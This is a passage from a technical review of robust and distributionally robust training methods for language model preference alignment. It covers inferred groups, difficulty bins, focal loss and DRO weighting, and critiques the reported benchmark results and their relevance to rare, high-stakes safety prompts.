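Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The method works if the first model learns a shortcut, such as relying on the background to identify a bird, because its mistakes then fall mostly in the groups where the shortcut fails. The first model must not train for too long, because if it fits every example, $E$ is empty and the second step is ordinary training.

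The team tested the method on the four datasets that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also used. The table shows accuracy on the worst group (the baselines differ from those in the previous section because each team tuned its own):

| Dataset | Average training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
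| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO and lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points. It closed only about half of the gap on MultiNLI, perhaps because few of the mistakes in $E$ came from the worst group. That group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the mistakes. In Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the data but 19.1% of the mistakes, so the mistakes were a fairly good guide to the group.

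Liu and colleagues also replaced each misclassified Waterbirds image with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the particular images hardly mattered, and the mistakes helped because they served as rough group labels. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) describes the method as inferring a "pseudo group label" for each example.

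A developer could apply the same idea to preference pairs by collecting the pairs that a first model misranks. But preference data is probably more like MultiNLI than Waterbirds, because labellers often disagree and even a good model will misrank many ordinary pairs. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 pairs are about poisonings, and that the first model misranks 40% of these and 25% of the rest. The set $E$ then contains 80 pairs about poisonings and 2,450 others. Counting each pair in $E$ five times raises the poisonings' share of the total weight from 2% to only 2.6%. Some of the 2,450 other pairs will have wrong labels, and the second model will train on those five times as often.

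### The labels that tuning still needs

*Just Train Twice* uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of these lower scores are below the table's scores for ordinary training, whose settings the team chose using group labels. Choosing by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization and longer training, which let the models fit the training data more closely.

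*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) points out that several methods that train without group labels still need them for validation. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports that every method in its comparison improved as more group labels became available for tuning.

The validation set can be small. *Just Train Twice* still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images, but dropped to 76.0% with half as many. A developer may therefore be able to choose settings with a hundred or so labelled examples, but someone still has to decide which groups to label. Checking the final model for rare failures takes more examples.

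The team also tried updating the list of mistakes during the second round of training. Updating it every 50 passes over the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%, but updating it every 10 passes gave 77.1%. This is a concern for reinforcement learning, where methods that infer groups have to keep updating them because the policy keeps generating new responses and a fixed list of mistakes soon goes out of date.

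### Splitting responses by their return

In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) inferred groups during RLHF. They used PPO, which trains the policy together with a critic, a second model that predicts the reward a response will receive. They added a classifier to the critic's last layer to estimate the probability that a response belongs to each of $M$ groups. The main experiments used two groups.

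Let $R_g$ be the mean return of group $g$, where the return is the total reward a response earns. The classifier learns to make the returns of the groups as different as possible, while the policy learns to raise the average return and shrink the differences:

$$\text{classifier: }\max\ \mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_M)\qquad\text{policy: }\max\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_M)$$

The two take turns, so the classifier keeps looking for a new split as the policy closes the old gap.

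The variance penalty can reward the policy for giving worse responses in the better group. Suppose the two groups are equally large and their returns differ by $d$. Then the policy's objective gives a weight of $\tfrac12(1+\kappa d)$ to the worse group's return and $\tfrac12(1-\kappa d)$ to the better group's. If $\kappa d$ is greater than 1, the second weight is negative, so the policy can improve its objective by lowering the better group's return. Group DRO may stop improving the better group, but its objective never rewards making that group worse. Zheng and colleagues used $\kappa=0.01$ in the main experiments. With $\kappa=1$, their method lost to PPO with a KL penalty more often than it won on harmful prompts and summaries, though not on helpfulness prompts. The negative weight may explain these losses.

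They also relaxed the KL penalty on harder data:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r(x,y)-\beta\,p(\text{easy}\mid x,y)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p(\text{easy}\mid x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that the response belongs to the easy group, which is the one with the higher return. With the paper's value of $\beta=0.05$, a response that is 90% likely to be in the easy group has a penalty weight of 0.045, and one that is 20% likely has a weight of 0.01. The policy can therefore move further from the reference model on hard prompts, which often need a bigger change.

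The classifier infers groups of responses rather than prompts, so a good and a bad response to the same prompt can end up in different groups, and the "hard" group may partly consist of bad responses to ordinary prompts. The method also compares returns across prompts, so a topic can look hard only because the reward model gives low scores to every response about it.

### Win rates on harmful prompts

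All the experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For the dialogue experiments, the team first fine-tuned it on 52,000 conversations that users had shared. The preference data was Anthropic's public dataset of about 161,000 training comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate experiment trained the model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the new method's responses with those of other methods. The table counts wins and losses from the new method's side:

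| Test prompts | Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | PPO with a KL penalty | 40.4% | 33.7% | 25.9% |
| Harmful | DPO | 29.6% | 40.9% | 29.5% |
| Helpfulness | PPO with a KL penalty | 29.5% | 63.8% | 6.7% |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 33.2% | 52.9% | 13.9% |
| Summaries | PPO with a KL penalty | 34.1% | 48.2% | 17.7% |
| Summaries | DPO | 30.4% | 48.1% | 21.5% |

Human judges gave similar results. On harmful prompts, they preferred the method to PPO with a KL penalty by 38.7% to 25.8%, and to DPO by 30.5% to 26.5%.

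On harmful prompts, the method was clearly better than PPO with a KL penalty, but GPT-4's ratings showed no difference between it and DPO, which is simpler and uses no groups. Zheng and colleagues report a statistically significant difference from DPO ($p=0.014$), but they tested whether wins, ties and losses each make up a third of the results. Frequent ties can make that result significant even if wins and losses are equal.

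The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show that both parts helped. These are again GPT-4's judgments on harmful prompts, with PPO with a KL penalty as the opponent:

| Version | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4% | 33.7% | 25.9% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 35.2% | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| No variance penalty | 31.1% | 38.8% | 30.1% |
| Full method with ten groups | 47.6% | 36.2% | 16.2% |
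| Group DRO on the inferred groups | 31.0% | 47.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the gain came from the variance penalty. The relaxed KL penalty alone gave a lead of only one point. Using ten groups instead of two worked much better on harmful prompts but increased the losses on summaries. Group DRO won less often than the variance penalty, but with two groups it also lost less often, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid making responses worse might prefer it.

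The out-of-distribution test used harmful requests from a different dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The method won more often than on the original test data in most comparisons. Its win rate fell slightly only when its summaries were compared with those from DPO and from the model before reinforcement learning. The most striking change was against PPO without a KL penalty, where the method's loss rate on summaries fell from 32.2% to 12.8%. This is evidence that the training carries over to new sources of prompts, but neither source consists of rare or unusually hard prompts.

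None of these win rates shows that the hard group improved, because each covers a whole test set. Suppose 20% of the harmful prompts are hard, and the new method wins only 10% of comparisons on them and loses 60%. If it wins 48% and loses 17.4% on the other prompts, its overall result is still 40.4% wins and 25.9% losses. The paper plots training rewards and returns for the two inferred groups, and the gap between the groups narrows, but it gives no test results for the hard group. A smaller gap could also mean that the easy group got worse.

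A winning response isn't necessarily safe, either. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether it is better to rob a Girl Scout cookie table in the morning or the evening. The new method's response first says the robbery may be easier late at night, then strongly advises against it.

### Difficulty bins that change during training

Difficulty is simpler to measure for problems with checkable answers. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues use pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight responses to a problem is correct. They estimate it for each prompt from the policy's recent attempts and sort the prompts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. Prompts move between bins as the policy improves, but only when their estimates pass a boundary by a set margin, so that they don't switch back and forth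 by chance.

Pass@8 is a generous measure:

| Chance that one response is correct | Pass@8 | Bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0–10% (hardest) |
| 5% | 34% | 30–40% |
| 10% | 57% | 50–60% |
| 30% | 94% | 90–100% (easiest) |
| 95% | almost 100% | 90–100% (easiest) |

A problem that the policy gets wrong 70% of the time is in the same bin as one that it nearly always gets right.

The first of their two methods, Prompt-GDRO, gives bins different weights in three steps:

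1. Compute the mean loss $\bar\ell_b$ of the prompts from bin $b$ in the current batch.
2. Update a running score, $S_b\leftarrow0.88\,S_b+0.12\,\bar\ell_b$.
3. Multiply the GRPO advantages of every prompt in the bin by $e^{0.65S_b}$, up to a maximum of 15.

The running score smooths out noise, since one unusual batch moves it only 12% of the way toward that batch's value. Using the mean loss removes what the paper calls frequency bias. Suppose one bin has 900 prompts with a mean loss of 0.2, and another has 20 prompts with a mean loss of 1.5. The total loss is higher in the first bin (180 against 30), so a method that compared totals would favor the common, easier prompts. With means, each prompt in the rare bin gets about 2.3 times the weight of a prompt in the common one. In the experiments, the team also divided each bin's loss by the bin's share of the batch, which helps rare bins further.

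In Prompt-GDRO, a bin whose score stays 1 point above another's gets 1.9 times as much weight per prompt, however long the difference lasts, whereas in the group DRO update, a group that stays worst eventually gets nearly all the weight. Prompt-GDRO's weighting limits the damage from a bin that can't improve, but also makes the method focus less on the worst bin.

The loss is a questionable measure of difficulty here. GRPO standardizes the rewards for each prompt, so the advantages average to zero whether one of eight responses succeeds or seven do, and the reward part of the loss is zero for every prompt at the start of each update. Differences in loss between bins can come only from the KL penalty and from changes to the policy later in the update. This may help explain why the weights tended to be higher for fairly solvable prompts early in training. Multiplying the advantages also can't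 help with a prompt on which every response fails, because its advantages are all zero.

The second method, Rollout-GDRO, instead varies the number of responses per prompt from 2 to 12, depending on the prompt's bin, and keeps the average at 4. This can help with hard prompts, because a prompt with a 5% success rate has a 19% chance of at least one success in 4 responses and a 46% chance in 12 responses.

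Panaganti and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the best number of responses for a bin is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$, where $v_b$ measures how noisy the gradient is on the bin's prompts. If two equally common bins have noise levels of 1 and 9, the noisier bin should get three times as many responses, such as 6 when the other gets 2. The algorithm learns by trial and error which number works for each bin, without calculating $v_b$, and applies a penalty for each response to keep to the budget.

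In practice, the extra responses went mainly to prompts of middling or low difficulty. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the paper reports that at one point over 80% of the budget went to bins with a pass@8 of at least 50%, which held less than 20% of the prompts. That figure can't be a share of all responses, because under the stated limits a fifth of the prompts could receive at most 60% of them, but it still shows that the budget shifted toward these prompts. This makes sense for efficient training, since the policy learns nothing from prompts it always fails, but it is close to the opposite of protecting the hardest prompts.

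### Better averages in mathematics

Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3-Base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and science benchmarks. They report the best checkpoint from each run:

| Model size | Pass@8 with GRPO | With Prompt-GDRO | With Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
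| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are between 5 and 7 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of up to 13.1% for Prompt-GDRO and 10.6% for Rollout-GDRO.

The table gives overall scores, and the paper has no benchmark results for the hardest bin. The closest evidence is a small study of Prompt-GDRO on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler version of group DRO, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The weights were spread over about 24 groups, so these were not the ten difficulty bins.

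The paper also tracks how many training prompts stayed in the hardest bin. About 45% were still there at the end of training for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and almost none for the 8-billion-parameter model. Without the same counts for ordinary GRPO, it's unclear how much the new weights contributed.

In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) use only two levels of difficulty. They start from DAPO, which discards prompts whose responses all succeed or all fail. They double the advantages of correct responses whenever fewer than half of a prompt's 16 responses are correct. On seven mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 34.6% to 39.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 41.5% to 46.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base, with gains on both the hardest and easiest benchmarks. Multiplying by 2.5 instead of 2 gave smaller gains.

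Their explanation is that discarding prompts distorts the advantages. With 8 responses and a success rate of 10%, they calculate that discarding prompts nearly doubles the average penalty on a wrong response and leaves the average reward for a right one unchanged. But the average penalty rises only because the discarded batches, in which every wrong response had an advantage of zero, no longer count towards it. In the remaining batches, the advantages still sum to zero. The doubling clearly helped in these experiments, but perhaps for a different reason. It can't help with the hardest prompts, because DAPO still discards any prompt without a correct response.

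### When the reward is a judgment

In mathematics, a program can compare the model's answer with a known one, so a low success rate nearly always means the policy is failing. In safety training, the reward usually comes from a reward model or another language model. Panaganti and colleagues leave both unreliable rewards and safety objectives to future work. For their results to carry over to safety training, it would have to meet several conditions that are easy to meet when answers can be checked.

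The judge would have to recognize bad responses to the prompts that need protection. Suppose a reward model scores a confident but wrong answer about poisoning higher than advice to call a doctor. Once the policy learns to give the wrong answer, its rewards will be high, and every method in this section will treat the prompt as easy. If the judge instead gives low scores to good advice, the prompt will look hard, and extra weight will push the policy further away from that advice. Relaxing the KL penalty on hard prompts adds to this risk, because it gives the policy more freedom where the reward model may have had the least training. People would have to check the judge's decisions separately for each kind of high-stakes prompt.

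The measure of success would also have to change. One correct solution in eight attempts is a useful sign of progress in mathematics, but in an emergency the other seven answers would be a disaster. If the policy gives good advice about the swallowed farm chemical 40% of the time, pass@8 is 98% and the prompt goes into the easiest bin. A better measure for safety is the chance that all eight responses are good, which here is less than 0.1%.

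Finally, the policy must sometimes give a good response. A developer may not notice when it never does, because small differences in a judge's scores can look like a training signal.

Zheng and colleagues used a learned reward model and harmful prompts, so their experiment is closer to safety training than the work on mathematics is. But GPT-4 rated their results on harmful prompts no better than DPO's, and they didn't test the hard group separately. Neither line of work has yet shown that inferred groups protect rare, high-stakes prompts.

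### Choosing between labelled and inferred groups

Labels are the better choice for dangers that a developer can describe in advance, such as poisonings or threats of self-harm. The developer will need some labelled examples for validation anyway, and labels make training easier to tune. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the five best settings for each method, worst-group accuracy varied less for methods that used group labels, so a developer who can do only a few training runs is more likely to get a good result with labels.

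Inferred groups are more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of. Before giving the model's mistakes extra weight, the developer can read a sample of them. If several involve confusing two medicines with similar names, the developer can make those cases a labelled group with its own tests. If most are unfunny jokes or pairs with doubtful labels, the extra weight would mainly go to those.

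A developer can also combine the two approaches by labelling the high-stakes categories and then dividing each one by difficulty, so that hard questions about poisoning are weighted only against other questions about poisoning. Two or three difficulty levels are probably enough, because splitting 200 prompts into ten levels leaves about 20 in each.

Labelled groups can also hide dangerous failures on a few prompts. Suppose a category has 1,000 questions about medicines, and the model always answers 990 of them correctly. The other ten involve two drugs with similar names, and the model gets them wrong 90% of the time. The category's success rate is still 99.1%, so group DRO would give it little weight. Dividing the category by difficulty would separate out the ten questions, provided the judge can distinguish the two drugs.

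Grouping prompts by success rate wouldn't separate the question about paracetamol, on which the model gives a dangerous number once in a thousand responses. Even by the stricter measure, the chance that all eight responses are good, the question scores 99.2% and falls in the easiest bin. The developer has to protect it based on someone's judgment of the harm a wrong answer could do, because the success rate doesn't reflect that harm.

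## Reweighting individual examples by their loss

A developer can also do without groups and give every training example its own weight. The objective then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_w=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i w_i=1$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. With $n$ examples, the average objective is the case where every weight is $1/n$. A developer can fix the weights before training or recompute them as the losses change. Loss-based weights need no labels but, like inferred groups, they don't reflect the harm a mistake would do.

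### Weights fixed in advance

An importance weight corrects for a known difference between the prompts in the training data and those in deployment. If a prompt $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in training and $q(x)$ in deployment, its weight is proportional to $q(x)/p(x)$. Suppose questions about poisoning make up 2% of the training pairs and 10% of deployment prompts. Each of those pairs then gets a weight of 5 and every other pair gets a weight of about 0.92, so the weighted loss reflects the mix of prompts in deployment.

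Inverse-frequency weighting gives each of $K$ groups the same total weight by setting $w_i=1/(Kn_g)$ for each example in a group of size $n_g$. If one group has 200 pairs about poisoning and the other has the remaining 9,800 pairs, each poisoning pair gets 49 times the weight of a pair in the other group.

A severity weight is proportional to people's rating of the harm a bad response would do. If the 200 poisoning pairs have a severity of 10 and the rest have a severity of 1, the poisoning pairs' share of the total weight rises from 2% to 17%. Severity weights are the simplest way to make the objective account for potential harm, and they can protect an easy question like the one about paracetamol. But they have a limited effect on pairs the model already ranks well. In DPO, a pair with a margin of 4 has a gradient weight of only 0.018. A severity of 10 raises it to 0.18, still well below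 the 0.5 that every pair has at the start of training.

### Focal loss

Focal loss, which comes from research on detecting objects in images, shrinks the loss on examples that the model already gets right. For a preference pair with margin $m$, let $p=\sigma(m)$ be the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. Then

$$\ell_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p)^\gamma\log p$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the ordinary loss. With $\gamma=2$, a pair with $p=0.9$ keeps only 1% of its loss, while a pair with $p=0.1$ keeps 81%. The effect on the gradient is larger than the DPO loss's own shift towards unlearned pairs:

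| Margin | Gradient weight in DPO | With focal loss, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

In the earlier example with 49 correctly ordered pairs for every wrongly ordered one, the correctly ordered pairs had a combined weight of 5.8, and the wrongly ordered pair had a weight of 0.88. Focal loss changes these weights to 0.24 and 1.08, so the wrongly ordered pair now has most of the weight. No pair's gradient weight can exceed about 1.13, so focal loss works mainly by reducing the weight of easy pairs rather than amplifying hard ones.

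### A ball around the training data

DRO derives its weights from a statement about how far the deployment prompts might differ from the training data. The developer chooses a distance $D$ between distributions and a radius $\rho$, then trains for the worst distribution within that radius of the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell_\theta]$$

The ambiguity set is a ball around $P$. Under total variation distance, the radius is the largest share of probability that can move. If questions about poisoning go from 2% to 10% of prompts and the mix within each kind of prompt stays the same, 8% of the probability has moved, so a radius of 0.08 covers the shift. The same ball contains much stranger shifts, such as one where an extra 8% of the traffic is copies of the one prompt with the highest loss. Training prepares the model for the worst shift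 in the ball, which may not be the likely one.

A total variation ball around a training batch contains only reweightings of that batch's examples. If the training data has no prompts in Tigrinya, reweighting can't add them.

The worst weights are easy to find because moving weight $\delta$ from example $j$ to example $i$ changes the weighted loss by $\delta(\ell_i-\ell_j)$. The loss increases most when weight moves from the lowest-loss example to the highest-loss one. In a batch of ten with a radius of 0.1, the highest-loss example's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the lowest-loss example's falls to 0.

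KL divergence measures the distance as $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$, where $p_i$ are the original weights and $q_i$ the new ones. To find the worst weights, maximize $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$ with a multiplier $\tau$ for the limit on the distance and a multiplier $\mu$ for the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\ell_i-\tau\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+1\Big)-\mu=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad q_i\propto p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}$$

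The weights therefore grow exponentially with the loss. The multiplier $\tau$ acts as a temperature, and a smaller radius gives a higher temperature and more even weights. A third common distance is chi-squared, $\sum_i p_i(q_i/p_i-1)^2$. Its worst-case weights increase linearly with the loss as long as none of them would be negative.

Here are all three for the same batch, each with a radius of 0.1:

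| Loss | Total variation | KL ($\tau=1.38$) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.066 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.096 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.109 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.121 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.243 | 0.182 |

The weights under total variation depend only on the order of the losses, so the top example would get 20% of the weight whether its loss was 2 or 5. Under KL with the same temperature, a loss of 5 would give it 74%. Total variation is more sensitive to batch size. In a batch of 1,000, the same radius would give the top example just over 10% of the weight, about a hundred times its normal share.

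All three methods take weight from the examples the model finds easiest. The paracetamol question would often be one of them.

### Robust reward models, PPO and DPO

Mandal and colleagues applied total variation balls to each stage of preference training. For reward models and for DPO, every training step has three parts:

1. Draw a small batch of preference pairs.
2. Find the weights within distance $\rho$ of equal weights that make the batch's loss as high as possible.
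3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

For reinforcement learning, the batch contains prompts with newly sampled responses, and the extra weight goes to the response with the lowest reward after the KL penalty. Mandal and colleagues analysed natural policy gradient but used PPO in their experiments, where they multiplied the rewards and advantages by the weights.

Unlike the other two versions, the reinforcement learning version compares reward scores between prompts, even though the Bradley-Terry model doesn't make those scores comparable. A single low score can also come from an easy prompt whose response happened to be poor.

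Mandal and colleagues prove that training converges for models whose score is a linear function of fixed features. Finding the worst-case weights within a batch of $n$ examples, instead of over the whole dataset, adds an error that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. Ignoring the constant factor, this error is 0.08 for a batch of 1,000 and 0.42 for a batch of 16. The experiments used batches of 16 pairs per processor for reward models and 8 for policies, so the guarantee is weak at these batch sizes.

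### Results for safety and for difficult pairs

The team trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on Unified-Feedback, a large public collection of preference data, using 400,000 pairs for the reward models. They tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. The Gemma figures are means of five runs:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
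|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| Gemma, $\rho=0.1$ | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| Gemma, $\rho=0.2$ | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma, $\rho=0.4$ | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| Gemma, $\rho=1.0$ | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 97.5% | 61.4% | 86.8% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Mistral, $\rho=0.1$ | 97.5% | 59.4% | 87.4% | 66.0% | 77.6% |
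| Mistral, $\rho=0.2$ | 97.5% | 56.1% | 86.9% | 74.6% | 78.8% |
| Mistral, $\rho=0.4$ | 90.8% | 46.3% | 83.4% | 56.0% | 69.1% |
| Mistral, $\rho=1.0$ | 83.0% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 59.9% | 66.4% |

Safety scores barely moved with a small radius, but with a large one they fell by up to 33 points for Gemma and 10 for Mistral. Although the method gives extra weight to the hardest training pairs, both reward models became less accurate at every radius on Chat-Hard, which consists of deliberately difficult pairs.

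The clearest gain was Gemma's 4.6 points on reasoning at a radius of 0.2, which is about two standard errors. In one run, most of the gain came from a single mathematics subset, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Mistral's accuracy on the same subset fell from 51.0% to 39.8% at a radius of 0.1 but rose to 57.9% at 0.2. Mandal and colleagues say it isn't clear why robust training should help with reasoning.

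Training was also unstable at larger radii. The five Gemma runs at a radius of 0.4 averaged 61.0%, but the paper also lists a single run at that radius that averaged 74.6%. That was the best result of any Gemma model in the comparison. A developer who trained only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the method.

One experiment came close to testing prompts that are rare in training. The team removed Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data from the training set, then tested the reward models on HHH Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Removing the data lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 83.3% to 78.2%. Robust training with a radius of 0.2 raised it to 80.6%, but a second ordinary model trained without the data scored 79.6%, so more than half of the 2.4-point gain could be chance.

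Robust DPO did better on general preference tests. The table shows how often the policy ranked pairs correctly on new data from Unified-Feedback and on two datasets from other sources:

| DPO policy | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemma, $\rho=0.8$ | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemma, $\rho=1.0$ | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
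| Mistral, ordinary | 69.5% | 75.5% | 67.7% |
| Mistral, $\rho=0.4$ | 71.5% | 80.6% | 72.1% |
| Mistral, $\rho=1.0$ | 69.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |

These gains may come from faster learning rather than robustness. Robust training should trade some average performance on familiar data for protection against shifts, yet here it also improved results on Unified-Feedback. The ordinary models had only one pass over the data and may have been undertrained, in which case concentrating on high-loss pairs could have sped up learning. A comparison with ordinary DPO trained for longer would test this.

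The gains from robust PPO were smaller for Gemma, at most 1.2 points on HHH Alignment and 1.7 on MT Bench. The gains were much larger for Mistral, but they were measured against a poor baseline, since ordinary PPO had left that model ranking only 31% to 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

RewardBench has a subset of 100 dangerous requests, each with a refusal as the better response. After ordinary PPO, Gemma gave the refusal a higher probability than the harmful response on only 6 of them. After robust PPO, it did so on 2 to 7, depending on the radius. Ordinary DPO on 20,000 pairs also scored 6, and robust DPO scored between 4 and 6. On a different set of requests that a model should refuse, robust DPO with a radius of 1.0 raised accuracy from 33.1% to 50.6%, and accuracy on harmless requests that resemble them rose from 72.8% to 77.6%. These results come from single runs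 and show which of two given responses is more probable under the policy, not what it would write. Robust training may help with some harmful requests, but it brought little or no improvement on the most dangerous ones in these tests.

### Shifts in preferences

People's preferences in deployment can also differ from those in the training data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, designed two versions of DPO for this problem. Their ambiguity sets cover the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels, so in principle they include changes in prompts too. However, the experiments only changed the preferences.

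KLDPO uses the exponential weights above. The experiments used very low temperatures, between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so each update depends almost entirely on the pair with the highest loss.

WDPO uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. This ball can include examples that resemble the training data without appearing in it. Finding the worst such distribution directly would be too expensive, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation that adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

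$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\|\nabla_z\ell(z)\|^2\big]}$$

Here $z$ is a training example, and the gradient measures how much the loss changes when the example changes slightly. WDPO therefore favours policies whose loss is stable under such changes, and doesn't reweight examples.

For simple policies, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the parameters learned by robust training. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ training pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

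In their most direct test, they trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training preferences and got much worse as they diverged, while both robust versions remained stable. In another test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on preferences that combined two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five measures: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and an overall score. Three of these were not used in training, and there was no separate score for safety. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures.

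They also tested larger models on standard capability benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, switching from ordinary DPO to KLDPO raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to as much as 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to as much as 0.24, but lowered the score for multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. A mathematics score of 0.03 is so low that ordinary DPO may have damaged the model, and KLDPO may only have done less damage. The main comparison doesn't include scores from before preference training, which would show whether this happened. None of the main experiments tested harmful requests or rare kinds of prompt.

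### Shifts in the source of responses

KL weights can let a few outliers dominate training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, tried to prevent this with a method called DoRA. It addresses datasets that mix human-preferred responses with synthetic ones from language models. Classifiers first estimate how closely an example's responses resemble the human-preferred ones, and DoRA multiplies the example's loss by that estimate, $\tilde h_i$, before applying the exponential weights:

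$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DoRA}}=\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\tilde h_i\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)$$

An example with a high loss now gets extra weight only if its responses also look like the target data. The temperature $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments.

Zhu and colleagues also tested plain KL weights without the classifiers. They trained Mistral-7B with three methods that learn from ranked lists of responses, and GPT-4o compared the results with reference responses. These are the win rates:

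| Task and method | Ordinary | Plain KL weights | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, DPO for lists | 75.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Dialogue, RRHF | 76.5% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| Dialogue, LIRE | 72.8% | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Summaries, DPO for lists | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.3% |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0% | 52.8% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5% | 70.0% | 81.0% |

Plain KL weights helped by a point or less in three of the six cases and hurt by 8 to 17 points in the other three. DoRA improved on ordinary training in five of the six. The ambiguity set covers different sources of responses, not different kinds of prompt, and the evaluation doesn't report harmful requests separately. In the dialogue test, GPT-4o judged only which response was more helpful, a criterion that could favour a harmful answer over a refusal.

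### Weights within a response

A long response can be mostly right and contain one bad step. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, therefore reweighted spans, which are short stretches of a response. Their method cuts each response into at most eight spans at points where the model gave its next word, or part of a word, a probability below 5%. The ambiguity set then covers different weightings of the spans in a batch. The KL version uses exponential weights, and the chi-squared version minimizes

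$$\bar L+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean span loss and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

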